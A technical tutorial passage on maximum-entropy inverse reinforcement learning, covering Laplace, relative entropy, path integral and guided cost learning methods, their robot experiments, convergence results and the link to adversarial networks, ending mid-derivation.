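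### A nonlinear reward with 15 parameters

Few applications have 110 million demonstrations. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a nonlinear reward with only one parameter per feature. The parameters form a point w in feature space, and the reward of a state falls with the square of its distance from that point:

r(s) = −½ d², where d = arcosh(√(1 + ‖w‖²) · √(1 + ‖φ(s)‖²) − w · φ(s)).

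This is the distance in a hyperbolic space of curvature −1, where volume grows exponentially with radius. The researchers also tried other curvatures. The effect of one feature on hyperbolic distance depends on the other features, whereas squared distance in flat space is a sum of separate terms, one per feature.

On Objectworld grids with 50 objects, a curvature of −4 gave the lowest expected value difference as demonstrations increased, lower than both linear MaxEnt and a neural network. Rusu and colleagues then fitted the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were a visitor's position and distances to 13 exhibits, giving 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network. The hyperbolic reward predicted these paths best too, but they had only 26 paths and tested on four.

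They also checked whether the interactions in the fitted reward matched the visitors' behaviour. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they compared the strength of the interaction with how strongly approaching one exhibit was associated with approaching the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the hyperbolic reward and 0.21 for the neural network, and only the first was statistically significant. However, fifteen parameters can't fit 78 interactions independently, and the eight strongest all involve exhibit 3 or exhibit 12, so the result is better evidence about those two exhibits than about particular pairs.

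Another reason for caution about the fitted values is that training doesn't use the exact gradient, so it can settle on parameters that don't maximise the MaxEnt likelihood. The exact gradient divides each state's contribution by sinh(d), which leaves distant states with almost no influence, so Rusu and colleagues left this factor out. At curvature −1, the omission multiplies the influence of a state at distance 1 by 1.2 and that of a state at distance 5 by 74.

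### State spaces too large to search

All of these methods need the transition probabilities and a planner that can go through the states again after each change to the reward. Roads suit this well because turns have predictable outcomes and most junctions have only a few exits. Continuous problems are much harder. Dividing each of d continuous variables into N values produces N^d states, as Rawat and Rust point out. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so ten values for each would give 10¹⁴ states, half a million times as many as Google's road network. The transition probabilities may also be unknown if the arm has to handle objects. Guided cost learning therefore replaces the planner with a policy trained on samples.

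## Robots without a model: local approximations and fixed samples

A robot arm has too many states to search, but estimating log Z does not always require a search. From 2011 to 2013, researchers tried two approaches that required less computation. One uses the slope and curvature of the reward around each demonstration. The other averages over the same batch of sampled trajectories as the reward changes.

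### A Gaussian around each demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. The starting state and the list of actions u then determine the trajectory, so its total reward is a function r(u), and the partition function Z is the integral of exp(r(u)) over all action lists.

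Their method replaces r with a quadratic approximation around the demonstrated actions. If g is the gradient of r there and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, then

r(u + x) ≈ r(u) + g · x + ½ xᵀHx.

The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian without its normalising constant, and its integral has a known formula. As long as the reward curves downwards in every direction,

log Z ≈ r(u) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log |−H| + (d/2) log 2π,

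where d is the number of action values in the trajectory and |−H| is a determinant. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. The log-probability of the demonstration is r(u) − log Z, so r(u) cancels:

ℓ ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly on a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second term is larger for a sharper peak. Suppose a robot chooses a single number u, the reward is −½k(u − m)², and the demonstration is u = 0. Then g = km and H = −k, so

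ℓ = −½km² + ½ log k − ½ log 2π.

This is the log-density at zero of a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/k. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic. With several demonstrations, the best fit sets m to their average and 1/k to their variance.

A demonstration therefore only has to be better than small variations of itself. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. They tested this on a simulated navigation task with one reward peak surrounded by four pits. Given demonstrations that were only locally optimal, their method learned a reward whose best paths matched those of the true reward. MaxEnt IRL on a grid failed to do this however many demonstrations it was given, although the coarseness of the grid also contributed to its errors.

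But the formula leaves out good trajectories far from the demonstration. Suppose the reward has a second peak of the same shape, but 3 units higher. It contributes e³, or about 20, times as much to Z as the demonstrated peak, so the demonstration's probability is about 1/21 of what the formula gives. Raising the distant peak further changes neither g nor H at the demonstration, so the objective does not penalise it. If the demonstrated trajectory is the best overall, methods that compare it with distant alternatives can learn more from it, as Levine and Koltun acknowledge.

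The method also needs the derivatives of the dynamics and of the reward features, so it cannot use features that jump between values. If a demonstration starts in a valley of the reward, log |−H| may be undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that bends the reward downwards in every direction, double its weight until every demonstration has a usable H, and gradually reduce the weight to zero during training.

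In return, the method needs no grid. With linearised dynamics, its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory. On a simulated arm, grid-based MaxEnt became intractable beyond two links, while the local method still learned good rewards for arms with more links.

It also learned three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. The average speeds of the learned aggressive and evasive drivers were within 1 km/h of those in withheld demonstrations. The learned tailgater followed other cars closely, as the person did, but averaged 97.5 km/h instead of 115.3. No true reward exists for these styles, so this comparison tests only how well the learned drivers imitate the person.

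*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extended the approximation to two interacting agents with separate rewards. Each agent treats the other's uncertain behaviour as part of its environment. The inferred rewards differed significantly from those inferred under a model in which the agents communicate instantly.

Known dynamics also allow sampling from the model directly. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a trajectory's actions a small step towards higher reward and adds noise. These samples follow the current reward, but each step needs derivatives through the dynamics.

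### Relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a model. They start with a baseline policy, which may simply choose actions at random. Let Q be the distribution over trajectories that this policy produces in the real environment. They look for the distribution P that solves

minimise KL(P || Q) subject to |Σ P(τ) φᵢ(τ) − μ_{E,i}| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

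The tolerance εᵢ allows for sampling error in the demonstrator's averages. The Lagrangian derivation is the same as for maximum entropy, with log [P(τ) / Q(τ)] in place of log P(τ), and gives

P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / Z_Q, where Z_Q = Σ Q(τ) · exp(r(τ)).

To estimate Z_Q, write Q(τ) as D(τ) · U(τ), where D is the product of the transition probabilities and U is the product of the baseline's action probabilities. Now run any policy π on the robot. A trajectory occurs with probability D(τ) · π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by this probability gives

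Z_Q = Σ D(τ)π(τ) · [D(τ)U(τ) exp(r(τ)) / (D(τ)π(τ))] = E_π[ω(τ)],

with ω(τ) = U(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / π(τ).

The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so the average of ω over sampled trajectories estimates Z_Q without a model. This is importance sampling. The same weights give the gradient for each reward weight θᵢ:

μ_{E,i} − Σ ω(τⱼ) φᵢ(τⱼ) / Σ ω(τⱼ) − εᵢ · sign(θᵢ).

Snoswell and colleagues prove that relative entropy IRL and MaxEnt IRL solve the same problem with different reference distributions. Relative entropy IRL keeps the trajectory distribution close to one defined by the transition probabilities and the baseline policy, while MaxEnt IRL uses the transition probabilities alone, which is equivalent to setting U(τ) to 1. If all trajectories have the same length and the baseline chooses evenly among the same number of actions at each step, U(τ) is constant and the two models are identical.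 If lengths vary and the baseline chooses evenly between two actions at each step, every extra step halves U(τ), which has the same effect as subtracting log 2 from the reward of each step.

For the driver with three routes, the fitted dislike of each minute depends heavily on the baseline. It is 1.06 with a uniform baseline, as before, 0.58 with a baseline that takes the routes on 50, 30 and 20 per cent of trips, and zero with the driver's own shares as the baseline. A relative entropy reward describes how the demonstrator differs from the baseline, so we can't interpret it without knowing the baseline. Like the trajectory form of MaxEnt IRL, the model also gives too much weight to gambles when outcomes are random.

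### Catching a ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The state was the positions and velocities of the ball and the cup, and the actions were accelerations of the cup. They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. The reward had 29 features, each split across ten time windows, giving 290 weights.

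To test the learned reward, they ran a local policy search in simulation, starting from the other seven movements after altering each one slightly so that the ball missed. When the reward was learned from 1,000 sampled trajectories, the movements found by the search caught the ball with an average success rate of 100% over three runs. A model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more samples.

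The set-up made success easier. One feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was the goal, and every search began close to a successful human movement. The test also doesn't show that the estimate of Z_Q was accurate. If no sampled trajectory catches the ball, the estimated average of the ball-in-cup feature stays at zero whatever its weight, so each gradient step increases the weight. The size of the weight is then meaningless, but a planner will still aim for the cup.

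A 50 by 50 grid world with a known reward allows a more direct test. From ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories, relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one. MaxEnt IRL had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, and the resulting model was too inaccurate for it to find the large reward at the goal. On a racetrack, where the dynamics were easier to estimate, both methods came close to the expert's performance.

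### Sampling near the demonstrations

Random actions rarely produce skilled movements, so Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, drew their samples from around the demonstrations. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015), in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, explain how this method, path integral IRL, works. For each demonstration τᵢ, it draws K smooth trajectories τᵢₖ from a Gaussian centred on τᵢ. It then maximises

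Σᵢ log [exp(r(τᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(r(τᵢₖ))].

The objective is high when each demonstration earns more reward than its neighbours. It is concave for a linear reward, and the original version adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Kalakrishnan and colleagues used it to learn how a robot should choose among arm postures and plan grasping motions. Mainprice and colleagues learned from seven reaching movements by people working side by side, and their method predicted new movements better than the baselines. They call the results preliminary, since the data came from only one pair of participants.

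Other methods use similar sums. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) started with one demonstration and 50 variations of it, then added the best trajectory for the current reward after each round. *Driving with Style* (2019) sums over the options that an automated car's planner has already explored. Arora and Doshi note that path integral methods scale well but are sensitive to the choice of samples.

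One reason is that these sums leave out the importance weights. An average of exp(r(τ)) over samples from q estimates Σ q(τ) exp(r(τ)), which is the relative entropy partition function with the sampler as the baseline. The fitted reward then reflects only how the demonstrations differ from the samples. For example, if both are normally distributed around the same point and the samples have twice the variance, the fitted reward has half the correct curvature. A policy that chooses trajectories in proportion to exp(r(τ)) then has twice the demonstrator's variance.

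In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) saw an error in the same direction when they removed the importance weights from their algorithm. On a simulated point mass with known trajectory distributions, the algorithm still learned roughly the right average trajectory but significantly overestimated the variance.

### How many samples would be enough

With importance weights, the estimate

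Ẑ = (1/N) Σ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

has the right average for any q that gives every feasible trajectory some probability. But the weights can vary enormously. Divide each weight by Z so that the average is 1, and suppose that the result is a product of independent factors, one per time step. Let each factor have a mean of 1 and a second moment (the average of its square) of 1.1. This happens if the sampler chooses evenly between two actions at each step and the model prefers one of them by about 66 to 34.

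The second moments multiply across steps, so after 100 steps the second moment of the product is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The relative standard error of Ẑ is the square root of (13,800 − 1)/N, so 1,000 samples give an error of about 370 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 1.4 million samples. A hundred steps is only five seconds of robot movement at 20 actions per second, the length that Finn and colleagues used. If the model preferred one action by only 55 to 45, the second moment after 100 steps would be 2.7, and a few hundred samples would be enough.

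In the 66 to 34 case, the median trajectory has a weight of about one two-hundredth of Z. A few very rare trajectories with huge weights make up the difference, and a small batch will probably contain none of them. In simulated comparisons, Finn and colleagues found that giving fixed-sample methods more samples generally did not help, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

### Why the estimate of log Z is too low

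The average of Ẑ is correct, but the likelihood contains log Z. By Jensen's inequality,

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z.

With a single sample, the left-hand side is

E_q[log (exp(r(τ)) / q(τ))] = E_q[r] + H(q),

which is exactly the variational bound from the max-min problem. The average shortfall is therefore KL(q || p_r), which is about 5.3 in the 66 to 34 example. Using more samples reduces it. For the three routes with θ = 1.06 and a uniform sampler, the average estimate of log Z is −1.021 with one sample and −0.855 with two, while the true value is −0.677.

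As with the sampler that never took route 3, training a flexible reward can exploit this error by raising the reward of a demonstrated trajectory missing from the batch. Aghasadeghi and Bretl include the demonstrations in their sum, so no demonstration's estimated probability can exceed 1. But the sum still omits good trajectories that are neither demonstrated nor sampled.

If the sampling distribution q equalled p_r, the trajectory distribution under the current reward, a single sample would give the partition function exactly. But p_r changes with the reward, so a fixed batch of samples cannot keep matching it. Guided cost learning therefore retrains the sampler as it updates the reward.

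## Guided cost learning: a robot that places dishes and pours almonds

Slotting a plate into a dish rack requires gentleness, which is hard to express as a formula. When Finn and colleagues wrote a reward for the task by hand, their robot learned a fast, aggressive motion and cracked a plate. In *Guided Cost Learning*, they instead learned the reward from human demonstrations, representing it as a neural network whose inputs are mostly raw positions and velocities. Earlier robot rewards had relied on carefully designed features, such as whether a ball was in a cup or, in table tennis, how far the ball was from the opponent's elbow.

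The learner controlled a PR2 robot through the torques of its seven-joint arm and had no model of the robot's dynamics, so every estimate of log Z had to come from motions the robot had made. Guided cost learning uses each motion both to improve the robot's controller and to estimate the partition function.

### One round of the algorithm

The first controller either moves at random or roughly tracks the average demonstration. Each round then has three steps:

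1. Run the current controller a few times (five in the simulated tests) and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward network by gradient ascent on the estimated likelihood, using demonstrations and importance-weighted trajectories from the whole collection.
3. Improve the controller a little on the new reward, using only the latest trajectories.

The gradient in the second step is

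E_E[∇r] − Σ wⱼ ∇r(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

The third step looks for a controller that maximises E_q[r] + H(q) without moving far from the previous one, q_old:

maximise E_q[r] + H(q) subject to KL(q || q_old) ≤ ε.

The second step is the reward's side of the max-min problem, and the third is the sampler's.

The controller update comes from earlier work by Levine and Abbeel. At each time step, the controller sets the torques to a linear function of the robot's state, plus Gaussian noise. The algorithm uses the latest runs to fit a linear model of the arm's response at each time step, then calculates the best linear controller for those models. The models are accurate only near the motions the robot has just made, which is the main reason for the limit on KL. The limit also keeps the controller from changing too much in response to a poor early reward. Fitting a hundred separate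 regressions would normally take many runs, but the arm behaves similarly at neighbouring time steps, so a rough model of all the data gives each regression a good starting point.

Most earlier IRL methods solved a whole planning problem within every reward update. Guided cost learning instead updates the reward during the search for a controller, so learning the reward requires no robot runs beyond those already used in that search.

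### Weights for a controller that lags behind

After a small improvement, the controller still isn't optimal for the current reward, so its trajectories don't follow p_r. The importance weights correct for this. In the three-route example, the reward already fits at θ = 1.06, so the true gradient is zero. A uniform sampler averages 2.0 minutes per trip and the driver averages 1.4, so without weights the gradient is 0.6 and the update makes θ too large. With importance weights of 1.04, 0.36 and 0.12 for trips on the three routes, the weighted average time is 1.4 minutes and the gradient is zero.

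For this reason, as Gleave and Toyer explain, the learner doesn't have to train the sampler to optimality, and a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough. With weights, the reward update uses an estimate of Z instead of the lower bound in the plain max-min problem. A better sampler still helps because it makes that estimate more accurate.

The collection in the second step holds trajectories from many past controllers, and dividing each by the density of the controller that produced it can give extreme weights. Suppose that half the trips come from a uniform sampler and half from a controller that takes route 3 once in a thousand trips. If that controller happens to take route 3, the trip gets a weight of 0.0416 / 0.001, or about 42, when the true Z is 0.51. Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density over all k distributions that supplied samples:

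Ẑ = (1/M) Σ zⱼ exp(r(τⱼ)), with zⱼ = 1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ qᵢ(τⱼ)].

"Guided Cost Learning" calls this average the fusion distribution. In the example, it gives route 3 a density of 0.167, and the same trip gets a weight of 0.25. The correction is exact if each distribution supplied the same number of samples.

### Why the demonstrations join the samples

To save computation, each gradient step uses a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch of sampled trajectories. Suppose one step uses a demonstration of route 1 and two sampled trips, on routes 2 and 3. The estimated log-probability of the demonstration is r(route 1) − log Ẑ, where Ẑ includes only routes 2 and 3. Lowering the rewards of both routes by 10 raises the objective by 10, and lowering them further raises it without limit. Finn and colleagues report that small batches often made the objective diverge.

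They remedy this by adding the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories, as Aghasadeghi and Bretl had also done. Ẑ then always includes a term for the demonstration, z · exp(r) / M, so the estimated log-probability can't exceed log(M/z). In the example, with three trips and a uniform density of one third, M and z are both 3, so the limit is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

To weight a demonstration, the learner needs the density of the distribution that produced it, which is unknown when the demonstrator is a person. Finn and colleagues assume the demonstrations come from a single Gaussian over trajectories and estimate its mean and variance.

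### A flexible reward and two penalties

In reward form, the network computes

r(x, u) = −‖A y(x) + b‖² − w‖u‖²,

where x is the input from the robot's state, u is the vector of torques, and y(x) is a list of 20 or 100 features that the network learns. At the start of training y(x) simply copies the input, so the reward begins as a quadratic function and becomes more complicated only if the data require it.

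In the simulated tasks the network had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters and at most 40 demonstrations to fit. The usual safeguard, a penalty on the size of the parameters, works poorly here because some parameters affect the reward far more than others. Finn and colleagues penalise the behaviour of the reward along a trajectory instead. Leaving out the torque term, their two penalties are

g_lcr(τ) = Σ [(r(xₜ₊₁) − r(xₜ)) − (r(xₜ) − r(xₜ₋₁))]²,

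g_mono(τ) = Σ [max(0, r(xₜ₋₁) − r(xₜ) − 1)]².

The first penalty, for "local constant rate", applies to demonstrations and samples and favours a reward that changes steadily. Step rewards of −9, −6, −3 and 0 give a penalty of 0, and step rewards of −9, −9, −9 and 0 give a penalty of 81. The steady slope gives a policy search some guidance at every step, whereas the second reward gives none until the last step.

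The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and discourages drops in reward as the demonstrator approaches the goal. Finn and colleagues describe the aim as strictly monotonic improvement, but the formula as printed penalizes only drops of more than 1 per step.

They tested the penalties on two simulated tasks, starting the sampler from either random motions or the demonstrations. The first penalty improved performance in all four cases, and without it the arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second helped in three of the four. These gains come from prior knowledge about the task rather than from the data. Gleave and Toyer note that the penalties and the form of the network suit tasks that involve reaching a goal. Running, for example, has no final state to approach, so there is less reason to expect the reward to rise steadily.

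### A test with a known answer

To test whether the algorithm recovers the right distribution, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions, in which a point mass travels to the origin from different starting positions. The KL divergence between the learned trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66 when the algorithm used the demonstrations' true densities in the importance weights and 272.71 when it had to estimate them. The Gaussian approximation therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, where the demonstrations from each starting position were in fact Gaussian.

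The better result has a divergence of 2.3 per time step, which is not negligible, although Finn and colleagues describe the result as very close to the truth. Two normal distributions with the same mean have that divergence when the first has nearly eight times the variance of the second. In the test, the error is spread over several variables, so the error in each is probably smaller.

The entropy term was essential. Without it, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but zero variance, because the best way to maximise reward alone is to repeat a single motion. Like the version without importance weights, this one might look acceptable to someone who checked only the average motion.

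### Navigation, reaching and peg insertion

The simulated comparison used three tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. Peg insertion has a 26-dimensional state, and contact between the peg and the table makes the dynamics abrupt. The competing methods were relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, both extended to neural-network rewards. Guided cost learning generally succeeded at more complex tasks than either.

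The sample counts slightly favoured the older methods because the comparison excluded the further runs they needed to train a controller on the learned reward, whereas guided cost learning had already trained its controller. However, the demonstrations came from the same policy search method that guided cost learning uses, which probably made them easier to match than human movements.

### Plates and almonds

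In the real-robot experiments, people guided the PR2's arm by hand through each task. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a given slot of a rack without breaking the plate. In the second, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, which meant keeping its cup upright on the way, finding the target cup from camera images, and tipping the almonds out at the right place. A separate network had already learned to reduce each image to a few feature points, because learning a reward directly from pixels had failed.

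Placing the plate counts as a success if it goes into the correct slot without damage. For pouring, the success rate is the share of 15 almonds that end up in the target cup, averaged over two positions of that cup.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: learned controller | Guided cost learning: reward reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
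| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning used fewer sampled motions than relative entropy IRL, so more data can't explain its advantage. It used 90 for the dish, compared with 100 for relative entropy IRL. For pouring, it used 75 at one cup position and 130 at the other, compared with 150 at each. Both methods started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations and used the same network and penalties, so the main difference was that guided cost learning kept improving its sampler.

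The affine reward has the same outer formula, but y(x) is the raw input instead of learned features. This makes the reward quadratic in the input, so it favours either a single state or states in which some quantities vary in proportion to others. It can't represent "stay upright until the cup is close, then tip". At best, it can favour more tilt at shorter distances, which would spill almonds on the way. This is a likely reason for the score of zero, although Finn and colleagues conclude only that the affine reward is not expressive enough.

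The main text and appendix report different numbers of demonstrations. The main text gives 25 to 30 for both robot tasks, while the appendix gives 20 for placing the dish and 30 for pouring. For the simulated tasks, the main text gives 20 to 32, but the appendix gives 40 for navigation. These differences hardly affect the comparison between methods, because all of them learned from the same demonstrations, but they make it uncertain how many demonstrations the method needs.

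### A good controller with a poor reward

In the pouring experiment, the controller learned during training put about 13 of the 15 almonds into the cup. When Finn and colleagues used the learned reward to train a new controller for another cup position, only about five went in. Training had produced a good controller, but the reward was much less useful for the new position.

Their explanation is that the reward was "local", meaning it explained behaviour well only near the demonstrations. A few dozen demonstrations cover little of the variation in a task. When the robot learns the reward and the controller together at a new cup position, it learns from its own failures which details separate a good pour from a bad one. A reward learned earlier for a different position lacks that information.

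The sampler that never took route 3 had the same problem on a smaller scale. On the robot, the first controller tracked the demonstrations and each update could change it only slightly, so training corrected the reward only in a narrow region around the demonstrations. A controller that starts from scratch can move outside this region, where the network has largely extrapolated the reward.

The learned reward may not be the only cause of failure, since policy search can also fail on a correct reward. The scores alone don't separate the two causes. One check would be to compare the learned reward of a failed pour with that of a successful one at the same cup position. If the failed pour had the higher reward, the reward would be wrong, and if it had the lower reward, the search would have missed a better motion.

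Reusing the dish reward worked perfectly, but this was an easier test. The network's inputs were the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, so a new slot produced the same kind of input as an old one. For pouring, the network had to infer the cup's position from visual features. The choice of inputs, rather than the difficulty of pouring, may therefore explain some of the gap between 100 and 34 per cent.

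Finn and colleagues suggest training on a series of different cup positions until the reward works for new ones. They also note that, until then, one can keep the learned controller and discard the reward. This is a reasonable way to get a robot to pour almonds, but it doesn't provide a reward that transfers.

### When alternating updates converge

Guided cost learning updates its reward before it has fully optimized the controller for the current one, and the 2016 paper doesn't prove that this process converges. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) explains that if the controller isn't fully optimized, the reward update can point far from the direction that improves the fit.

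Zeng, Garcia and colleagues proved in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) that a related algorithm converges. Each round takes one policy step, then one reward step. The policy step computes the current policy's soft Q-values and makes each action's new probability proportional to exp(Q). The reward step compares one demonstration with one trajectory from the new policy. It uses no importance weights, so the result depends on the policy staying close to the best one for the current reward.

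Let e_k be the largest error in the Q-values after round k, and let δ be the most that one reward step can add to it. The core of the proof is the inequality

e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + δ,

where γ is the discount factor. The policy step shrinks the old error and the reward step adds a little new error, so over time the error settles at or below δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100δ. Halving the reward steps halves the error but also slows the reward's progress. Zeng and colleagues balance the two by making the step size proportional to 1/√K for a run of K rounds. The average error in the policy and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

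If the reward is linear, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm approaches the best fit. For a nonlinear reward, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may fit as poorly as the two-weight network with both weights at zero. The proof also requires the reward's gradient to change smoothly with the parameters. Guided cost learning's network doesn't meet this requirement, because the gradient jumps when one of its rectified linear units switches on.

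The theorem also assumes exact Q-values, which a learner can't compute for a robot. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the exact step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for maximum entropy reinforcement learning, so the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. From a single demonstration on each of five simulated robots, the version whose reward depended on states and actions still reached 80 to 98 per cent of the expert's score.

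Two later papers remove the need for exact Q-values. In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) estimate them from simulated trajectories that can start from any state and action. For finite problems and linear rewards, they prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, plus any error that arises because no reward in the chosen class fits the expert exactly. Getting the resulting policy within ε of the expert's takes about 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Neither result guarantees that the recovered reward is the expert's true reward.

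Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, extend the theory to neural-network rewards. Their algorithm makes a single approximate update to the Q-values per round and uses a different step size for the reward, so that the policy can adjust as the reward changes. They prove that it finds a reward within ε of the global optimum in about 1/ε⁸ steps if the reward and Q-value networks each have one very wide hidden layer. Such networks behave almost linearly near their random starting weights, which restores much of the simplicity of the linear case. Halving the error, however, takes 256 times as many steps. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions and very wide layers, whereas the PR2's torques are continuous and its reward networks had hidden layers of only 64 and 80 units.

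Even when the learner converges on average, a single reward update can make the fit worse. Suppose the learner starts at θ = 0 on the three routes and moves to θ = 3 while keeping the uniform policy fixed. Its estimate of the log-likelihood rises from −1.099 to 0.70, but the true value falls to −1.251, whereas a small step would have raised it.

To prevent such overshooting, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, subtract a penalty that depends on how much the reward has changed. This gives a lower bound on the true log-likelihood that is exact at the current reward, so any update that raises the bound also raises the likelihood. The penalty limits each change to the reward, whereas guided cost learning limits each change to the controller. The proof again assumes the learner can compute the best policy exactly.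 The theory allows only small steps, so the practical version adjusts its step sizes during training. In tests on simulated robots and animal behaviour, it matched or beat leading IRL methods and trained more stably.

### Faster updates and payment fraud

Recent robotics papers change how the learner generates samples or how quickly it uses them. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate each trajectory by solving an optimal control problem instead of adding random noise, so that a small set is informative enough to estimate the partition function. Ghanem and colleagues want to infer an opponent's goals while the opponent is still moving. Guided cost learning can't easily do this, because the logarithm of a sum over trajectories doesn't split into one term per observation. They use an upper bound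 that does, so the learner can update its reward network after each observed state and action without storing whole trajectories.

Outside robotics, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies alternating updates to payment fraud. The demonstrators are fraudsters on the payment platform of Ant International. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and an action is the next payment, including the card, device, amount and waiting time. The aim is to generate realistic fraud for training the company's detectors.

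The algorithm compares the features of real and generated payment sequences, updates a linear reward, and improves the policy on that reward plus an entropy bonus. It draws new sequences from the current policy each time and uses no importance weights. Payment outcomes are uncertain, so reweighting whole trajectories by exp(r(τ)) would bring back the error from the risky shortcut.

He and colleagues included a control to show how much the learned reward contributes. The control used the same policy network and the same way of proposing payments, but only copied the fraudsters' choices. They measured the share of all fraud that fell within the 2 per cent of payments the company's main detector ranked as riskiest. Adding the control's sequences to the detector's training data lowered this share by 0.4 percentage points, while adding sequences from the IRL policy raised it by 1.6 points. In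 a 30-day live test on part of the company's traffic, the share rose by 3.2 points for one detector and 2.8 points for another. The system caught 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses.

The learned reward also led analysts to a pattern of rapid retries with several cards at a fixed amount, followed by retries at a lower one. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95 per cent of the fraudulent sequences in a separate set and 0.25 per cent of the legitimate ones. The reward therefore helped identify behaviour that is more common in fraud, but it is less clear whether its weights measure what fraudsters want. The weights also depend on the chosen features, on limits that He and colleagues placed on their size, and on a simulator that supplied the outcomes of generated payments.

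## A discriminator that contains the reward: guided cost learning as an adversarial network

Guided cost learning alternates between fitting a reward that separates demonstrations from samples and improving a controller on that reward. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also train two models against each other. In a second 2016 paper, Finn, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that one change to the usual GAN turns it into guided cost learning.

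*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, which consist of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator receives an equal mix of real data and generated samples and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real. If the data have density p and the generator has density q, the best discriminator maximises p log D + q log(1 − D) at each x, which gives D = p / (p + q). For the driver with three routes and a uniform sampler, D is 0.68, 0.38 and 0.23. Once the generator matches the data, the best D is one half everywhere.

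### Putting the model inside the discriminator

An ordinary GAN trains a network to output D directly. But if the learner can evaluate q, only p is unknown, and Finn and colleagues put the MaxEnt model in its place:

D(τ) = p_r(τ) / (p_r(τ) + q(τ)), where p_r(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Z is now a number that the learner trains along with the reward. The log-odds of this discriminator are

log [D / (1 − D)] = r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ),

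so it is a standard binary classifier with −log Z as its bias and log q(τ) subtracted from its input. The discriminator is optimal when exp(r(τ)) / Z equals the demonstrator's density, whatever the sampler does. In an ordinary GAN, the best discriminator changes whenever the generator changes. Finn and colleagues expect the new form to make training more stable for this reason.

### The equivalence in three steps

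The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss:

L = −E_E[log D] − E_q[log(1 − D)].

Let m(τ) = ½ p_r(τ) + ½ q(τ). Then D = p_r / 2m and 1 − D = q / 2m. Write E_mix for an average over an equal mix of demonstrations and samples. Apart from a constant,

L = log Z − E_E[r] − E_q[log q] + 2 E_mix[log m].

Start with Z, which appears in the first term and inside m. Setting the derivative to zero gives

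1/Z = E_mix[exp(r) / (Z² m)], so Z = E_mix[exp(r) / m].

This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from guided cost learning, with the demonstrations included among the samples. The only difference is that it approximates the demonstrator's unknown density with the current model p_r instead of a fitted Gaussian.

The reward appears in the second term and inside m. With Z at its best value, the direction that lowers the loss is

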